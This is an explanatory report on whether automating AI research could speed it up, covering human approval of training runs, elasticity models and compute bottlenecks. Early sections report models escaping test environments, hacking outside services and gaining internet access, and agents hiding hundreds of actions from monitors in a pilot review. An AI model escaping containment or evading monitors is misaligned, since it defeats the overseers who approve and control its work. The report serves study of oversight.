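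Some of these decisions also depend on what a laboratory values. In one week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of the compute that Anthropic spent on AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the compute spent on research driven by AI. AI could estimate what more safety work would achieve, but experiments can't determine how much risk a company should accept.

Managers don't control everything that happens to the chips. Most of those that Astra lost in August went to work on other models.

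### Approving and stopping large runs

People at OpenAI halted training of its most advanced models twice in 2026.

The first halt, the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, came after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company wanted smaller runs to first provide more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

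In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, and this time it also stopped using them internally, so any AI researchers running on those models had to stop work too.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the September pause began. OpenAI announced this on 23 October and launched a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Together, the two pauses lasted 25 days, or about 7 per cent of the year, and neither covered every model.

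AI helped to end the second pause. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and used them to move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and restarted training. People decided to restart, but they relied on agents for some of the most important evidence.

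Evidence like this can be incomplete. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes. A manager who approves a run because the monitors show nothing wrong could therefore be mistaken, even if they were careful.

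### Inability or choice?

People still do some of these jobs because AI would do them worse, and others because the laboratories don't want AI to do them. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which reason applies, but a company's plans give some indication.

OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), such a system could set its own research questions and conduct experiments with less human supervision. The plan suggests that OpenAI sees no reason in principle why people must choose the questions. People choose them now mainly because they are better at it than AI systems, and the same is probably true of judging most experimental results.

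Even if a model became better than any person at predicting whether a large run was safe, there would be a good reason for people to keep deciding whether to approve it. The model's predictions can't resolve doubts about whether the model itself is trustworthy. OpenAI says that whether to proceed with automated research must depend on preserving human control and on democratic choices.

People review code both to catch bugs and to oversee Claude. They add to Claude's own review as long as they find bugs that it misses. If they stopped finding any, a laboratory could let Claude approve a change to the colour of a button, but it might still want a person to approve changes to the software that monitors Claude.

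As AI improves, it will tend to take over the jobs that people keep because of their ability. The jobs they keep by choice could last much longer, but only if the laboratories are willing to accept the delay. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argues that a laboratory that stopped alone would mainly change who was in the lead. A company that fears losing its lead might therefore drop an approval step it still believes in.

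A laboratory could also keep requiring human approval while that approval comes to mean less. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If agents write the code, run the experiments and test the result for safety, the person who approves the next run may have little evidence beyond the agents' own reports. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks for no obvious reason and they realise they no longer know what they have been working on.

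## How much can the remaining human work hold research back?

A laboratory where people did only a tenth of the research might work ten times or even hundreds of times as fast as before. The speedup depends on how far additional AI work can make up for a shortage of human work.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that the processors can share. If a share $p$ of a job goes $N$ times as fast and the rest goes no faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

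$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

Suppose a research project takes a person 100 hours, and AI could do 90 of them. If AI works ten times as fast as the person, the project takes 19 hours, and if it works a hundred times as fast, 10.9 hours. Even if AI does its part instantly, 10 hours of human work remain, so the project can go at most ten times as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same calculation to AI agents, with human thinking about the new parts of a task as the share that never speeds up.

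Amdahl's law assumes the job stays the same, so each project still needs its 10 hours of human work, however much of the rest AI does. John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with more processors take on bigger problems. Researchers can also change the job. Someone who used to spend a day choosing the ten most promising experiments out of a hundred can let agents run all hundred, replacing some of her judgement with extra AI work. But running more experiments won't help if she hasn't decided what would count as a good result.

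### Tasks that can partly replace each other

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) allows for this partial replacement. He divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary, and assumes that AI can do a share $\alpha$ of them. A fixed staff of human researchers, $L$, can do any task. A fixed stock of chips runs AI researchers, which supply an amount of machine labour, $X$. If $L$ is 1 and $X$ is 10, the AI researchers can do ten times as much work as the human staff, but only on the tasks they can do. Better algorithms raise $X$ without new chips.

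To get the most research done, the laboratory puts all its people on the tasks that AI can't do. Its research capacity is then

$$R = \left[\alpha^{1/\sigma} X^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma} L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the task elasticity, σ_task, which Tadepalli takes to be below 1. If AI can do so many tasks that there isn't enough machine labour to go round, some people go back to helping with those tasks, and capacity is simply $L + X$.

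With $\sigma$ below 1, the exponent on $X$ is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero as machine labour grows. That leaves a ceiling on research capacity:

$$R_{\max} = L(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

At an elasticity of 0, the ceiling equals Amdahl's limit. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61, which gives a much higher ceiling. When AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is 5.9 times what the human staff could do alone, compared with 2 times under Amdahl's law. When AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the ceiling is about 366 times, compared with 10 times.

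Those ceilings assume unlimited machine labour. The table shows what a laboratory gets with less, if $L$ is 1.

| Machine labour ($X$) | Capacity if AI can do 50% of tasks | Capacity if AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 |

When AI can do half the tasks, raising machine labour from 10 to 100 units lifts capacity only from 4.3 to 5.5, because human work is the bottleneck. When AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the same increase lifts capacity from 11 to 68. A laboratory with 10 units of machine labour couldn't exceed a capacity of 11 even if AI could do 99 per cent of the tasks, because people and AI together supply only 11 units of work.

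Ten units may not be far off. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in November 2026. However, an agent's day may be worth much less than a person's.

### When would progress keep speeding up?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* assumes AI that can do all AI research. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, and he asks whether progress could still keep speeding up without more researchers or chips. Because ideas get harder to find, this happens only if each doubling of the laboratory's total research to date more than doubles both its machine labour and the limit that human work sets on research.

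He uses "efficiency returns" for the number of times machine labour doubles, and "capability returns" for the number of times the ceiling doubles. Both have to exceed 1. If only machine labour grows fast enough, progress slows as research capacity nears the ceiling. If only the ceiling rises fast enough, the laboratory has to spread too little machine labour over more and more tasks.

Both numbers can be estimated from growth rates:

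$$\text{efficiency returns} = \frac{g_E}{g_R} \qquad \text{capability returns} = \frac{g_H}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

Here $g_E$ is the growth in how much work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, $g_H$ is the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks, and $g_R$ is the growth in research effort. Tadepalli measures research effort by staff numbers at leading laboratories, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year. As continuous annual rates, research effort grew at 0.86 and efficiency at 0.92, which gives efficiency returns of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

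He has no direct data on how fast the human share is shrinking, so he infers it from METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI model completes with 50 per cent success, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In METR's figures from January 2026, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more training compute. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work left to people.

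| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations in which it exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |

At the central estimates, doubling the total research done gives the laboratory about 2.1 times as much machine labour and a ceiling 11 times as high. Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with different input values. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, only the capability condition in 37 per cent and only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent.

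He warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of self-sustaining acceleration, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. He is more confident in the comparison between the two conditions, where the efficiency returns were lower in 80 per cent of simulations. On these data, the human share of research shrinks fast enough, and a shortage of machine labour is more likely to stop the acceleration.

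But a fall of about 6 per cent would bring the efficiency returns down to the threshold of 1. They rest on four measurements that disagree widely. Judging by the price of running models, efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year. A study that retrained old kinds of model found that the gains that don't depend on a model's size came to only 2.6-fold over 11 years. Three of the four measurements go back to about 2012, while the staff figures start in late 2022, when laboratories began hiring very quickly. If research staff had grown only half as fast since about 2012 as those figures show, the efficiency returns would be about 2.1.

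*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also cites somewhat higher central estimates, of 1.2 to 1.9, from three areas of AI research. Machine labour may therefore be less of a limit than Tadepalli's central estimate suggests.

### How well can one task replace another?

According to Tadepalli, learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration occurs, while learning the exact task elasticity would remove only 2 per cent. The second figure seems odd because the ceiling depends so heavily on the elasticity. The table assumes that AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks.

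| Task elasticity | Ceiling | Capacity with 100 units of machine labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 55 |
| 0.61 | 366 | 68 |
| 0.83 | about 760,000 | 82 |

Increasing the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.83 raises the ceiling several thousandfold, but capacity rises only from 55 to 82, because the laboratory runs short of machine labour long before it nears the ceiling. The elasticity matters much more when it is close to 0.

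Even an elasticity of 0 needn't stop the acceleration, because it would cut the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.35, which is still above 1. Amdahl's law limits the speedup to tenfold while people do 10 per cent of the work, but the limit would rise to a hundredfold if their share fell to 1 per cent.

Tadepalli says nobody has estimated this elasticity. He takes 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, which gives a range of 0.17 to 0.83. Two other economic models use 0.5 and 0.67. These values are based on how easily whole economies replace workers with machines, so they are weak evidence about whether more coding can make up for less judgement.

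Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, addresses the question more directly, using Anthropic's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to. He assumes that these engineers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up only the coding. If every line of code needed a fixed amount of other work, code output could at most double, because even engineers who spent no time coding would have only twice as much time for the other work. The table shows what an eightfold rise, impossible in that case, would require at other elasticities.

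| Task elasticity | Speed-up in coding | Time still spent coding | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.8-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9-fold |

Kwa thinks it is reasonable to assume that coding has sped up less than 23-fold and still takes more than 17 per cent of engineers' time, so he concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

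One weakness of this estimate is that AI may write longer code to do the same job. He roughly allows for this by counting the extra lines as only 4.4 times as much useful code, and an elasticity of 0.3 would then need a speed-up of about 20-fold instead of 114-fold. So 0.5 is a plausible elasticity, but not a firm minimum. The estimate also compares coding with all other research work combined, and coding may be a poorer substitute for judgement than for, say, writing up results.

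On these assumptions, eight times as much code leads to less than three times as much research. The rest of the work is already holding engineers back, though far less than it would if every line of code required a fixed amount of that work.

### Does a longer time horizon mean less human work?

The capability returns depend on AI automating shorter tasks before longer ones. But much of the work that people still do at the laboratories doesn't take long. A researcher may need only ten minutes to decide that a result is wrong, and an AI that can code for ten hours may still be worse at making that judgment. If so, a longer time horizon won't be enough to automate it.

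METR's test tasks also leave out much of what makes research hard. They are scored automatically, have a clear scope and involve little outside context. METR rates how messy each task is on a scale of 0 to 16, and the average is 3.2. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that tests of AI research skills also don't account for ambiguous goals or the time it takes to learn whether a change has really improved a model.

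The estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates 60 per cent of the remaining work is also shaky. Tadepalli fits a Pareto distribution, in which the share of work in tasks longer than $T$ hours is proportional to $T^{-k}$. He estimates that $k$ is 1.31 from 96 tasks that METR timed people doing. Only 15 of them took longer than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5. METR also chose the tasks for a test, so their lengths may not match those of real research.

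His range for $k$ runs from 0.52 to 1.87, so a doubling automates between 30 and 73 per cent of what is left. At the low end, the capability returns fall to about 1.4. If the task elasticity were also 0, the returns would be about 0.5, and human work would stop the acceleration.

Anthropic's automation index provides a rough check, because it weights tasks by the staff time spent on them. The share of work that Claude didn't lead fell from about 99 to 74 per cent between February and August 2026, a rate of about 1.8-fold a year. The growth in time horizons, including the part due to more compute, implies a much faster fall in the human share, of about 12-fold a year. Using the index instead of time horizons would reduce the capability returns to about 0.8, below the threshold.

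Six months of evidence from one company isn't enough to show how much the remaining human work can hold research back, and the answer depends on what counts as automated. If work that Claude does under close human direction counts, less than 10 per cent of the work is already left for people. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would limit progress.

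People might also keep a small share of the work permanently, which would eventually end the acceleration. If that share were 2 per cent, research could become at most 50 times faster under Amdahl's law, but up to about 23,000 times faster at an elasticity of substitution of 0.61.

### Switching tasks and waiting for decisions

Tadepalli assumes, much as Binder does for physical work, that people can move to whatever tasks AI leaves them. But a good programmer may be bad at choosing research questions. If AI did 90 per cent of the work and only the people who already did the remaining tasks could do them, only a tenth of the staff would be useful and the ceiling would drop from 366 to 37. Applying the same restriction at every stage of automation would cut the capability returns from 3.45 to about 2.1.

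Some human work also takes time that extra people can't shorten. Suppose each round of the loop takes AI ten days, and managers then take five days to decide whether to go ahead. If the AI work became instant, the loop would be only three times as fast, and doubling the number of managers might slow it down. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that progress can't become infinitely fast at a finite date unless the time needed for each round approaches zero. In Tadepalli's model, progress does become infinitely fast at a finite date when both conditions hold, because the model has no fixed delays. Adding a fixed approval period would rule this out but still allow a large speed-up.

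Using far more AI researchers at once could also be difficult. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that coordination methods have usually kept up with the number of researchers, but may not if automation increases that number extremely quickly. Tadepalli's model allows for duplicated effort, but he calibrates it on a period when staff grew 2.4-fold a year. A laboratory that suddenly had a hundred times as many AI researchers might waste a much larger share of their work.

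The model's most serious omission is experimental compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The model counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not the chips their experiments would need, so both of his conditions could hold while the AI researchers spent most of their time waiting for chips. He also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes better than any person at choosing experiments, which could get more out of the same chips.

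### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. The apples are possible improvements to an algorithm, and each one can be picked only once. If agents can reach a share $h$ of them, the share left on the tree is

$$h\,e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-h)\,e^{-r_H x_H}$$

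where $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are how quickly each finds apples for that money. Suppose agents can reach 60 per cent of the apples and find them five times as fast as people do.

| Amount spent | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 43% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 39% |
| 1 | 60% | 63% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% |

At first, money spent on agents achieves more than money spent on people, but doubling the spending on agents from 1 unit to 2 adds almost nothing. People then have to take over, and each dollar spent on them removes the same proportion of what is left as it did before the agents arrived. A new model therefore causes a one-time jump in progress rather than a lasting acceleration. If laboratories release models often enough, many small jumps could still look like smooth progress.

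The examples that Cunningham and Shetty collected mostly fit this pattern. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for two days on the code that trains a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, mostly adjustments to settings, which together made training about 11 per cent faster. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, a training method invented by people cut the time by 21 per cent, while two contributions from AI cut it by about 1 per cent each. These results came from weaker models than those available in late 2026, so they are limited evidence of what agents can achieve now.

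In this model, progress can sustain itself without people if each generation of agents extends the next generation's reach by more than its own reach grew. Whether this happens depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach. This requirement resembles Tadepalli's capability condition, but the model has no equivalent of his efficiency condition because Cunningham and Shetty assume that machine labour is plentiful. The limit in their model is therefore what agents can do, which Tadepalli thinks is less likely to be the bottleneck.

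Part of the disagreement comes from picturing different kinds of work. In Tadepalli's model, each new project brings new tasks, so more AI researchers are useful every time. This fits writing code or monitoring runs fairly well. The apple-picking model fits the search for improvements to a single algorithm, where agents can run out of easy ones.

A laboratory could find out which limit it faces by doubling machine labour while keeping its current model. If the model keeps finding improvements, the laboratory was short of machine labour. If it stops finding them, people have to find the rest until a better model arrives. Cunningham and Shetty expect people to matter most in pre-training, the long first stage of training a model, because testing whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive. Agents should get further with prompts and the software around a model, where each attempt costs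 little.

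## Can better ideas make up for a fixed supply of hardware?

An idea for improving an AI model is of little use until somebody tests it, and testing takes chips. Tadepalli, whose own model leaves out experimental compute, thinks it could be a strong complement to research labour, meaning that more of one helps little without more of the other. Suppose AI researchers propose a thousand changes to a training method in one morning, but their laboratory has enough chips to test only ten a week. Doubling the number of AI researchers would mostly add to the queue of untested ideas.

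The objection to a software loop rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can work out by reasoning alone which changes will improve a model, so ideas need testing.
2. Testing an idea means training or running models, which takes compute.
3. In a software loop, the stock of chips is fixed.
4. Better thinking can get only so much out of each chip, so beyond some point extra thinking adds little.

The first premise is mostly true, although some ideas need hardly any testing. If an agent rewrites a piece of code to do the same calculation faster, a few minutes on one chip will show whether it works. The second is true, but the compute needed ranges from an hour of training for a small model to a week on thousands of chips. The third is true by definition, but a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments if each one needs less compute. Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise, which the compute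 elasticity, σ_compute, quantifies.

### What unlimited thinking would add

In the formula from the first section, progress depends equally on thinking and compute, and both start at 1. If the compute elasticity $\sigma$ is below 1 and compute stays fixed, even unlimited thinking multiplies research effort by at most

$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

That is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 5 at 0.7.

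| Compute elasticity | 100 times the thinking | 100,000 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | no limit |

The value of 0.7 comes from a study of American manufacturing. Epoch AI used it to argue that a software loop would stall after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out this argument and then disputes it. It reports that economists' estimates for other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the limit anywhere between a twofold and a hundredfold gain.

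Early in a software loop, the exact elasticity may not matter much. With a hundred times as much thinking, an elasticity of 0.83 gives a sixfold gain and an elasticity of 1 gives a tenfold gain, and either would transform AI research. The gap becomes large only when thinking has grown many thousandfold.

But ideas get harder to find, so a laboratory needs growing research effort to keep up its pace. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the conditions under which progress would keep accelerating once AI can replace human researchers. In their model, the rate of improvement is proportional to $A^{\phi}F^{\lambda}$, where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $F$ is research effort. The exponent $\phi$ is below 1 if ideas get harder to find, and $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work.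 The weight of compute in research effort is $\gamma$. The last column of the table uses invented values of 0.4 for $\phi$, 0.7 for $\lambda$ and 0.5 for $\gamma$.

| Compute elasticity | Condition for acceleration | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | $\phi + \lambda > 1$ | 1.1, so progress accelerates |
| Exactly 1 | $\phi + (1-\gamma)\lambda > 1$ | 0.75, so it slows |
| Below 1 | $\phi > 1$ | 0.4, so it slows |

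The last condition is very hard to meet. If $\phi$ were above 1, a fixed number of human researchers could have started the acceleration without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

### Four laboratories, two answers

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one laboratory in one year between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated how many people the laboratory employed, what it paid them, how much research compute it used and what that compute cost.

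Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. A laboratory that could easily replace researchers with compute would have shifted its budget towards compute. A laboratory that needed the two in fixed proportions would simply have paid less for its compute. The elasticity is the slope $\sigma$ in

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where $K$ is research compute, $H$ the number of employees, $w$ their average wage and $r$ the price of a unit of compute. The slope came out at 2.58. At that value, when the price of compute halves relative to wages, a laboratory uses about six times as much of it per employee. Thinking and compute would then be good substitutes, and a fixed stock of chips wouldn't stop a software loop.

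Their second specification assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so it measures compute by the number of such experiments a laboratory can afford. Training runs have grown faster than the price of compute has fallen, which has made each near-frontier experiment more expensive relative to wages. Laboratories kept paying for them, as one would expect if they had no good substitute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without more experiments.

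The two estimates differ because calculations became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu repeated both with different data.

| Data | Compute as the input | Near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

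They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but an elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, so in that case compute would eventually be a bottleneck. The limit would be far away, at about 325 times the original research effort with equal weights. The estimate is also statistically consistent with an elasticity of 1.

The first specification has better data. But adding the size of training runs to the calculation reverses the answer, which shouldn't happen if that specification is correct.

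### A third of training compute, or nine times as much?

Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They estimated the compute used to train each laboratory's known models and divided it by three, because The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

Epoch AI's breakdown of the same year gives a very different ratio. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a research cost that OpenAI had spread over several years, so Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread and doubled it to $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates research from training, so Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion for research and development. Final runs took about a tenth of that, so experiments and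 other development work cost about nine times as much as final runs.

An error of this size would not change the slope if it were the same every year. If the true ratio had always been nine, for example, all the estimates of research compute would be too low by the same factor. Permanent differences between laboratories do not bias the slope either, because Whitfill and Wu allow for them. The ratio does differ between companies, from about 7 for Z.ai to 3.4 for MiniMax in Denain and Wu's figures.

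The estimates are wrong if the ratio changes over time, and it has probably changed since the period the data cover. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's projected spending on all research and development compute, including final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If the ratio had tripled while compute became ten times cheaper relative to wages, correcting for the tripling would raise the first estimate by about 0.5.

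The second estimate has a more serious problem. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every laboratory can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Research compute then drops out of the calculation, which already adjusts for training compute. This leaves only the relationship between prices and staff numbers, with no evidence of a laboratory choosing to run more or fewer experiments. The −0.10 is therefore very weak evidence that people and experiments must come in fixed proportions.

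Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring the elasticity directly, by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute. The amounts would have to differ greatly for the results to be clear. If labour and compute have equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 33 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, 41 per cent at 1 and 46 per cent at 2, and ordinary variation between teams could easily hide gaps that small. Increasing labour a hundredfold would multiply research effort by 2, 10 or 30, and those gaps would be hard to miss. No laboratory could enlarge a team that much with people, but it could with AI researchers.

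### How much does compute matter to begin with?

Forethought doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. The estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas a software loop could multiply thinking many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms redesign production around whichever input is plentiful. Forethought thinks fast AI researchers might redesign a laboratory's methods in days or weeks.

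Redesigning experiments to use less compute might itself require compute, though. A laboratory that wants to replace large experiments with small ones first has to run some large ones to learn when the small ones are reliable.

Forethought also finds the limits in the formula implausibly low. It argues that trillions of superintelligent researchers would surely make a laboratory's progress more than ten times as fast, and probably more than 30 times. It therefore puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1. This argument relies on an intuition about the point in dispute, and Forethought acknowledges that a sceptic could accept the lower limit.

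Researchers interviewed for AI 2027, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, guessed that they would make progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the compute, according to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). If compute and thinking had equal weights, the same cut would slow research by 68 per cent at an elasticity of 1 and by 82 per cent at 0.5. If the researchers are right, compute must have a much smaller weight than thinking.

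Laboratories' spending suggests the opposite. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the rest was compute and laboratories spend sensibly, compute's weight is about two-thirds. The table shows how much unlimited thinking could multiply research effort in each case.

| Basis for the weight of compute | Limit at an elasticity of 0.5 | Limit at an elasticity of 0.7 |
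|---|---|---|
| Laboratories' spending | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Equal weights | 2 | 5 |
| Researchers' guesses | 13.5 | 90 |

The choice of weight changes the limit more than the choice between these two elasticities. Both kinds of evidence have faults. The researchers were guessing about a situation they hadn't experienced, and the spending figure probably overstates the value of experiments because it includes the final runs a laboratory needs to have a product at all.

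Smaller companies provide a rough test of whether better ideas can compensate for less hardware, since they can borrow ideas from the leaders without paying for the original research. Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas are enough to make up for having a tenth of the compute. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so they still have to do their own testing even when they know what others have discovered.

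### Cheaper and better-chosen experiments

Better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If an improvement halves the compute needed to train a model to a given standard, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that standard. They can also run twice as many AI researchers. Since researchers and experiments both double, research effort doubles whatever the elasticity. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the condition for acceleration would return to $\phi + \lambda > 1$, and progress in the invented example would accelerate.

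The argument that better ideas can make up for a fixed supply of hardware fails if researchers have to test those ideas on models close in size to the largest ones. A better algorithm makes those models more capable, but each test still takes the same share of the laboratory's chips for the same time, such as a tenth of them for a month. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed for this reason. The limited data suggest that a software loop can't keep accelerating if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but it is unclear whether they have to.

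Forethought answers that the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute. Yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against fixed proportions. It is weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period and may have made up for the reduced number of experiments.

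Laboratories could also learn more from small experiments. If results from a model a thousandth of the size reliably predict results from the large one, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the compute it would need for one large test. Whitfill and Wu treat this reliability as fixed. AI researchers who could predict better from small models would, in effect, let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips.

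AI researchers could also save compute in simpler ways, by finding bugs before a run starts, stopping failing runs early and picking experiments that settle several questions at once. They could also improve the software around a finished model, which needs no large training run. Forethought argues that a laboratory needs only one of these approaches to work.

Some of these routes soon reach a limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a program uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. They also report a METR test in which an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, well before the gains from spending on human labour did. This was a single run on one problem, so it shows only that extra thinking by one kind of agent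 can stop helping.

### Algorithms that need scale

Small experiments may also miss the most valuable ideas. An earlier study estimated that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates where this gain came from.

In one study, researchers took a small modern model, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains together predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but the actual combined gain was only 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for improvements the researchers couldn't test, the total gain was still less than 100-fold.

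They then trained models of several sizes to compare the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. When they extrapolated to the compute used for large models in 2023, the gain from switching to transformers was about 350-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text gave a further 3.7-fold gain, and everything else gave 2.6-fold.

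Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the better rule account for 88 per cent of this on a logarithmic scale, and both help large models much more than small ones. A researcher who had tested the transformer only in a very small model would have seen a modest gain and might have dropped the idea. Testing every idea in a large model would avoid this mistake but would quickly use up the available computing time.

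Some past algorithmic progress may also have depended on the growth of compute. If a laboratory trained the same transformer design with more compute each year, its algorithms would appear to become about 63 per cent more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but would show no improvement against an ordinary transformer. This apparent progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

But the transformer's advantage depends on how much compute a laboratory has, not on whether that amount is growing. If a laboratory with a large fixed stock of chips discovered an equally good successor to the transformer, it could use it at full scale immediately. Researchers may also have found so many algorithms suited to large models because their laboratories were expanding. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with fixed compute might look for ideas that make better use of small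 runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

The 350-fold figure is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and small errors in the measured trend could change the figure a lot. The study also stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress.

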